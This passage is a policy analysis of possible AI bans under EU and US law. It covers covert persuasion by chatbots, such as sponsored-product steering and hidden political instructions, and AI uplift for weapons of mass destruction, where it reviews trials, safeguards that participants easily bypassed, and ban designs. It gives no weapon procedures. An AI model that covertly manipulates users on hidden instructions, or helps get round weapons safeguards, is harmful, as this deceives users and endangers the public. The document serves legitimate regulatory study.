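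Training a sales agent to sell more is not manipulative in itself, since the agent may learn to ask better questions. The case is different if the shop also tells the agent to favour its most profitable products and not to mention this. An experiment like the bookshop one can prove that such an agent changes decisions. Sponsored choices rose from 26.8 to 61.2 percent when the chatbot tried to persuade customers, so persuasion accounted for more than half of the sponsored choices, although no individual customer could prove that they would have chosen differently without it.

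The requirement of significant harm is the bigger obstacle. The books in the experiment's catalogue cost $7.40 on average. If an agent causes a million people to waste €5 each, the total loss is €5 million, but nobody suffers significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such threshold and would be the better law to use. If the same agent sells loans that customers cannot repay, the harm is significant. If it targets people already in debt, point (b) could apply as well.

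The company behind a popular assistant could secretly tell it to favour one side in a referendum. If ten million voters used the assistant, an effect of one percentage point would change 100,000 votes, which could decide a close result. That estimate is uncertain, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people's views are more settled than they are on basic income.

The case probably fails under Article 5 even if the effect is real, because the influence on each voter is minor and a changed vote is not a physical, psychological or financial injury. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that automated political targeting could similarly have a "significant effect" on citizens under data protection law without causing significant harm under the AI Act.

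The hidden instruction is easier to detect than its effect, because nobody could identify the one voter in a hundred who changed sides. Auditors can put the same questions to the chatbot every week and check whether its answers become more one-sided. Users may notice too. In the basic income study, those who had the secretly persuasive chatbot found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

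Other EU laws already regulate political advertising and large online platforms. The AI Act also lists systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, and in its 2026 review the European Commission promised to clarify whether some of the systems behind political disinformation belong in that category. If they do, they would face graduated obligations, which suit political disinformation better than a ban that depends on harm to individuals.

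### Why a capability ban fits badly

Manipulation meets the four premises for a flat ban less well than self-replication does. The harm can be irreversible for a victim but is seldom catastrophic for society. Seriously harmful manipulation has almost no lawful value, but the ability to persuade has a great deal. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A tutor who gets a bored pupil to study and a therapist who talks a patient out of drinking also need to be able to persuade.

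The line is also hard to define. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold for both bans as high and partly "highly subjective". Reviewing individual cases is slow, but it can work if authorities see a company's instructions and test results. Customers need this protection because they rarely notice the manipulation.

A capability ban would have to set a maximum level of persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues trained small, freely available models for persuasion and raised one model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. A limit low enough to cover that model would also cover many ordinary chatbots, and people could make a lawful model exceed the limit after downloading it.

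It makes more sense to ban harmful manipulation and add graduated obligations for systems that can persuade well. These obligations could require providers to keep records of hidden instructions, test their systems in the fields where people use them, and give auditors access to the results. Testing by field matters because Akbulut and colleagues found the largest effects in finance and the smallest in health. Their results also differed between countries. Signatories to the EU's code of practice already assess large-scale manipulation as a systemic risk.

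### The case for a wider ban

In the consultation for the European Commission's 2026 review, some respondents wanted to ban addictive design, AI companions or AI-generated personas for political messaging. The Commission answered that points (a) and (b) already cover the most harmful cases of addictive design and may cover harmful companions, and said it would monitor both. Political personas did not seem to meet the threshold for a ban.

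Supporters of a wider ban argue, with good reason, that harm is hard to prove. The company usually holds the evidence, the damage may take years to appear, and many small harms can add up to a large one. Before release, regulators can observe how a system behaves but not how it will affect users. If manipulation is wrong in itself, regulators should not have to wait until someone is harmed.

Deleting the words "significant harm" would go too far, because point (a) could then cover a shop's AI assistant that exaggerates a discount, with a possible fine of 7 percent of turnover. A ban on particular tactics could also catch useful speech, since a doctor's chatbot may need to frighten a smoker a little.

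A better way to widen the ban would be to list a few specific practices, as the annex to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does. One entry might read:

> No AI system may use guilt, fear or pleading to discourage a user from ending a conversation if the provider knows or should know that the user is under 18.

An authority could enforce this from the chat records alone, without proving what the messages did to the child. A provider would lose little by obeying. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, so that a chatbot could urge a suicidal teenager to stay in the chat until help arrived.

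A second entry could forbid a system that presents itself as an impartial adviser from disparaging competing products because someone has paid for it. Salvi and colleagues found that labels hardly help, so a ban could achieve more than another disclosure requirement. Auditors could check compliance by reading the system's instructions and comparing its product descriptions with and without them.

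Political manipulation is harder to define in a list of prohibited practices. A law could forbid companies from secretly instructing a model to favour a party, but a company could get a similar result by training the model on one-sided material, which would leave no instruction for an auditor to find. Auditors would then have to decide what counts as a neutral answer, which is itself a political question.

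## Help with building weapons of mass destruction

Treaties and criminal laws already forbid making weapons of mass destruction and helping others make them. A new prohibition for AI is therefore useful only for conduct those laws do not cover.

### Whether a developer "assists" an attacker

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars states from helping "anyone", in any way, to do what the treaty forbids. The matching clause of the Biological Weapons Convention is narrower, since it mentions only help to states, groups of states and international organisations. If a private company's chatbot helps an attacker, the company's home state is not normally in breach, because states are responsible mainly for companies they direct or control. But both treaties require members to prohibit the banned activities on their territory, so a developer's liability depends on national law.

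The treaty bodies also cannot substitute for national regulators. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW cannot compel an AI company to submit its test results for review or to consult anyone before releasing a model.

American law matters most here because many leading developers are American. The US Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* sets a penalty of up to life in prison for anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, or who knowingly assists "a foreign state or any organization" to do so. The assistance clause therefore doesn't cover helping a lone attacker. The chemical weapons statute is broader and covers knowing assistance to any person. Another federal law forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher knows that the person plans a violent crime.

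All these offences require knowledge. Prosecutors would probably need the general law on aiding and abetting to prosecute help given to a lone biological attacker, and that law is harder to satisfy. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that the helper must act with the purpose of making the crime succeed, not merely know about it.

Two earlier prosecutions show the difference. Juries convicted several managers of the website Backpage, who had edited prostitution advertisements to hide their purpose and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. FedEx kept delivering for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like any other customer, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot looks much more like FedEx.

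Prosecutors could instead accuse a developer of recklessness, which does not require a wish to help. Just Security considers this difficult too. A jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the fuel tank of its Pinto car, although prosecutors argued that executives had known of the defect. The table applies these principles to four situations.

| What the company did | Probable position under American criminal law |
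|---|---|
| Released a chatbot with good filters, which an attacker got around | Not liable, because it knew only that misuse was possible |
| Released a model with weak safeguards after its own tests showed that the model could help an attacker | Probably not liable, unless people died and a jury found recklessness |
| Learned that a particular user was planning an attack and left the account open | At real risk under the laws that require knowledge |
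| Sold an unfiltered model to people it knew wanted weapons, in order to help them | Liable if a customer commits or attempts the crime |

It is unsettled whose knowledge counts when a conversation makes a user's plans obvious but no employee has read it. American courts sometimes attribute employees' crimes to their company, but they have not decided whether a model's output can show what the company knew. Florida may provide an early test. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI because the man accused of a 2025 university shooting had allegedly asked ChatGPT about weapons, timing and location.

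The clearest gap is the careless release in the second row, which a new prohibition could cover before anyone is hurt and without proof of intent. A smaller gap is what companies do when they find a suspicious user. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in its incident database, records that OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had obtained such instructions but did not notify the authorities.

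### How researchers measure uplift

To prohibit a careless release, lawmakers need a way to tell which models give real help. Researchers use three main methods.

Knowledge tests compare a model's answers with those of experts. They are cheap and easy to repeat. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of practical virology. But these tests measure only what the model knows, and a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer.

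In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. This can reveal a danger, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the same person would have done as well with a search engine.

Randomised trials provide that comparison by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two early trials. In a test by OpenAI with 100 participants, access to GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage that was not statistically significant. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, language models made no significant difference to how viable teams' attack plans were.

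Four studies published in 2026 tested newer models on very different tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) tested beginners in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) gave beginners problems to solve on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues), a study led by Amazon, asked people to write attack plans with or without an unreleased model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* compared people using the company's own model, Beam, with people using Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

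| Study | Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work modelling the production of a virus | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little or no training in the field | Written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Material uplift only for radiological weapons |
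| Reflection | 20 novices | A written plan involving one dangerous virus | Median score of zero in both groups |

### The laboratory trial

The nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial to test hands-on work, which Hong and colleagues report. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them.

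The secondary results look somewhat better for the models. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. It also got further through the procedures. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may have helped modestly or not at all, but they probably did not triple the chance of success.

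Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. Fewer people succeeded than forecasters had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and practised forecasters before the trial. They predicted that 12 percent of participants would succeed without models and 27 percent with them.

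The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project.

### Written plans and the choice of baseline

Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that a model gave material uplift if it improved some part of the plans by at least 10 percent of the scoring range, the improvement was statistically significant, and this held both for plans written from scratch and for existing plans that people revised. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

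Only the radiological plans met that standard. For chemical weapons, the model improved the practical side of revised plans but not their science, so those plans might have met a looser standard. The developers then added training data and filters aimed at the radiological problem, and the model passed a retest before its wider release. No one carried out any of the plans, so all the scores rest on experts' judgment.

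Reflection used a different baseline, a world that already had Kimi K3, to judge how much risk Beam would add. Its judgment drew partly on a trial in which only two of the ten people using Kimi and one of the ten using Beam scored above zero. That is far too few successes to rank the two models.

Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense for a company deciding whether its own release matters, but it has a serious flaw as a legal test. If each new model may raise an attacker's chances by 10 percent over the last one, ten releases in a row can raise them by a factor of 2.6 without any company breaking the rule. A law should therefore measure uplift against sources other than AI.

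### The view that uplift is overstated

Sceptics argue that making a weapon depends on hands-on skills that text cannot teach. The laboratory trial supports them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people who had models became less convinced over time that the models helped.

Current AI agents also have clear weaknesses in practical biology. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratories had decided.

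The evidence on the other side has grown during 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the Active Site trial. In one task, 60 people with models had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method, and that the others had often gone wrong because the models gave them bad advice. Measured against those 29, the success rate rises from 21 percent to 41 percent.

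The 29 may have been unusually able, so the higher figure doesn't show that everyone else would have managed with better advice, but it does weaken the claim that practical skill was the main barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come largely from SecureBio, which works to prevent such misuse, but the recount of the notebooks does not depend on SecureBio's general outlook.

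In the computer-based study, which involved no laboratory work, novices with models outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did even better, so people were not getting the most out of them. However, the samples were small, and a few participants found some of the test questions online.

Trained scientists may be a greater concern than novices, because they already have the practical skills. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that there were five cases and that Anthropic acted voluntarily. These cases show that the concern extends beyond beginners, but they don't show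 that any of the scientists wanted a weapon. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for new study designs to measure uplift for experts, though such studies would be considerably harder to run.

On balance, the sceptics are right about the novices and models of mid-2025, at least for laboratory work. Their case is much weaker for the models of late 2026, which no published trial of comparable size has tested in a laboratory. Even a modest increase in each person's chance of success could matter if many people tried. If 1,000 people each had a 1 percent chance, multiplying that chance by 1.4 would mean 14 successes on average instead of 10.

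### Company risk ratings

Companies have acted before trials were conclusive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter protections than its earlier models had needed. Zhang and colleagues note that small trials showing notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons contributed to that decision. The same year, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical capability.

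These ratings were precautionary. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That uncertainty is a sensible reason to add a filter, but banning a model on the same basis would be drastic, because developers may never be able to rule out such help from a strong general-purpose model.

The ratings are also more informative about some weapons than others. Sofi observes that companies publish tests of whether their models could enable a pandemic but seldom explain whether the same models could assist a chemical attack. The radiological result at Amazon suggests this omission is a mistake. The difficulty of obtaining fissile material remains a strong barrier to building nuclear weapons, whatever a chatbot can explain.

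### Applying the four premises

This case has the most extreme possible harm of the three test cases, so it easily satisfies the first premise for a flat ban, that the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible.

The main problem is that the abilities that help with building these weapons also have lawful uses in medicine. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks, intended to help scientists understand diseases and develop treatments. A model that improves at those tasks will probably also become more useful to an attacker. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same overlap in chemistry, where tools that help inspectors anticipate new threats could also reduce the expertise needed to create them.

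It is hard to write a ban that regulators can check, because uplift is a matter of degree. Suppose a law banned models that double a novice's chance of success from 5 to 10 percent. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, more than five times as many as in the Active Site trial. A regulator would therefore have to rely mostly on cheaper tests with a safety margin.

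Case-by-case review is likely to miss some dangers, partly because laboratory trials are slow. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 but did not publish the results until February 2026, after companies had released stronger models. Two of the premises therefore favour strict rules, and the other two count against banning the capability itself.

### Four designs for a prohibition

| Design | Whom it binds | How people could evade it |
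|---|---|---|
| Ban on intentional use | Users | Lie about their purpose, stay anonymous or run a model at home |
| Ban on releasing models above an uplift threshold without safeguards | Developers and companies that offer the models | Test weakly, keep a model just below the line or move abroad |
| Ban on publishing the weights of such models | Anyone who would publish or host them | Publish from another country, leak the files or improve a weaker open model |
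| Limits on biological design tools or their training data | Toolmakers, universities and data archives | Use old copies, rebuild the data from published papers or train abroad |

A ban on intentional use would mostly repeat existing criminal law. Congress could close the gap for lone biological attackers by changing "a foreign state or any organization" in the biological weapons statute to "any person", as in the chemical statute. This change would not burden researchers, but it would do little to stop an attacker who is willing to risk life in prison. Requiring companies to report credible threats would do more, if the law defined those threats narrowly enough to exclude questions from curious students and novelists.

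The conditional ban on release would close the gap that leaves out careless developers. Scientists could keep using a powerful model, with filters for the public and fuller access for vetted laboratories. The ban depends on good safeguards, and those of 2025 were poor. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The developer should therefore have to prove before release that its safeguards work, and an outside evaluator should choose the tests.

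For published weights, no such condition is workable at present, because users can remove the safeguards. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that when a model runs on local hardware, misuse becomes harder to detect. A ban on publication could read:

> No one may publish an AI model's weights unless an approved evaluator has found that the model is unlikely to substantially raise a novice's or a trained scientist's chance of making a weapon able to kill many people, compared with using only non-AI sources. Before testing the model, the evaluator must remove its safeguards and give it suitable tools.

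This capability ban covers only one way of releasing a model. The developer could still offer the model through its own servers, so medicine would lose much less than under a ban on building it. The ban would burden researchers who need to modify a model or keep patient data on their own computers, though some could use secure facilities instead. Enforcement is the weak point because, if a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model, a national ban mainly holds back domestic developers. This design therefore needs international agreement more than the others do.

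Many specialised design tools are small enough for a university group to train and would fall below any computation threshold aimed at chatbots. A list of forbidden outputs would not work well either. The Future of Life Institute describes an exercise in which drug-discovery software generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, most of them on no government watch-list. These were computer designs, and someone would still have had to make the chemicals.

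Banning the tools would hurt the researchers who design drugs and vaccines with them. Limits on data could be narrower. A government could require archives to keep new data on what makes viruses more dangerous in a secure system, open to approved scientists, while leaving ordinary biological data public. This would not secure data that is already online. For chemistry, advisers to the OPCW (2025) favoured a milder approach of teaching developers their obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention and letting them regulate themselves. This could help academics who have never thought of their software as relevant to weapons, but it gives no protection against a developer who ignores the advice.
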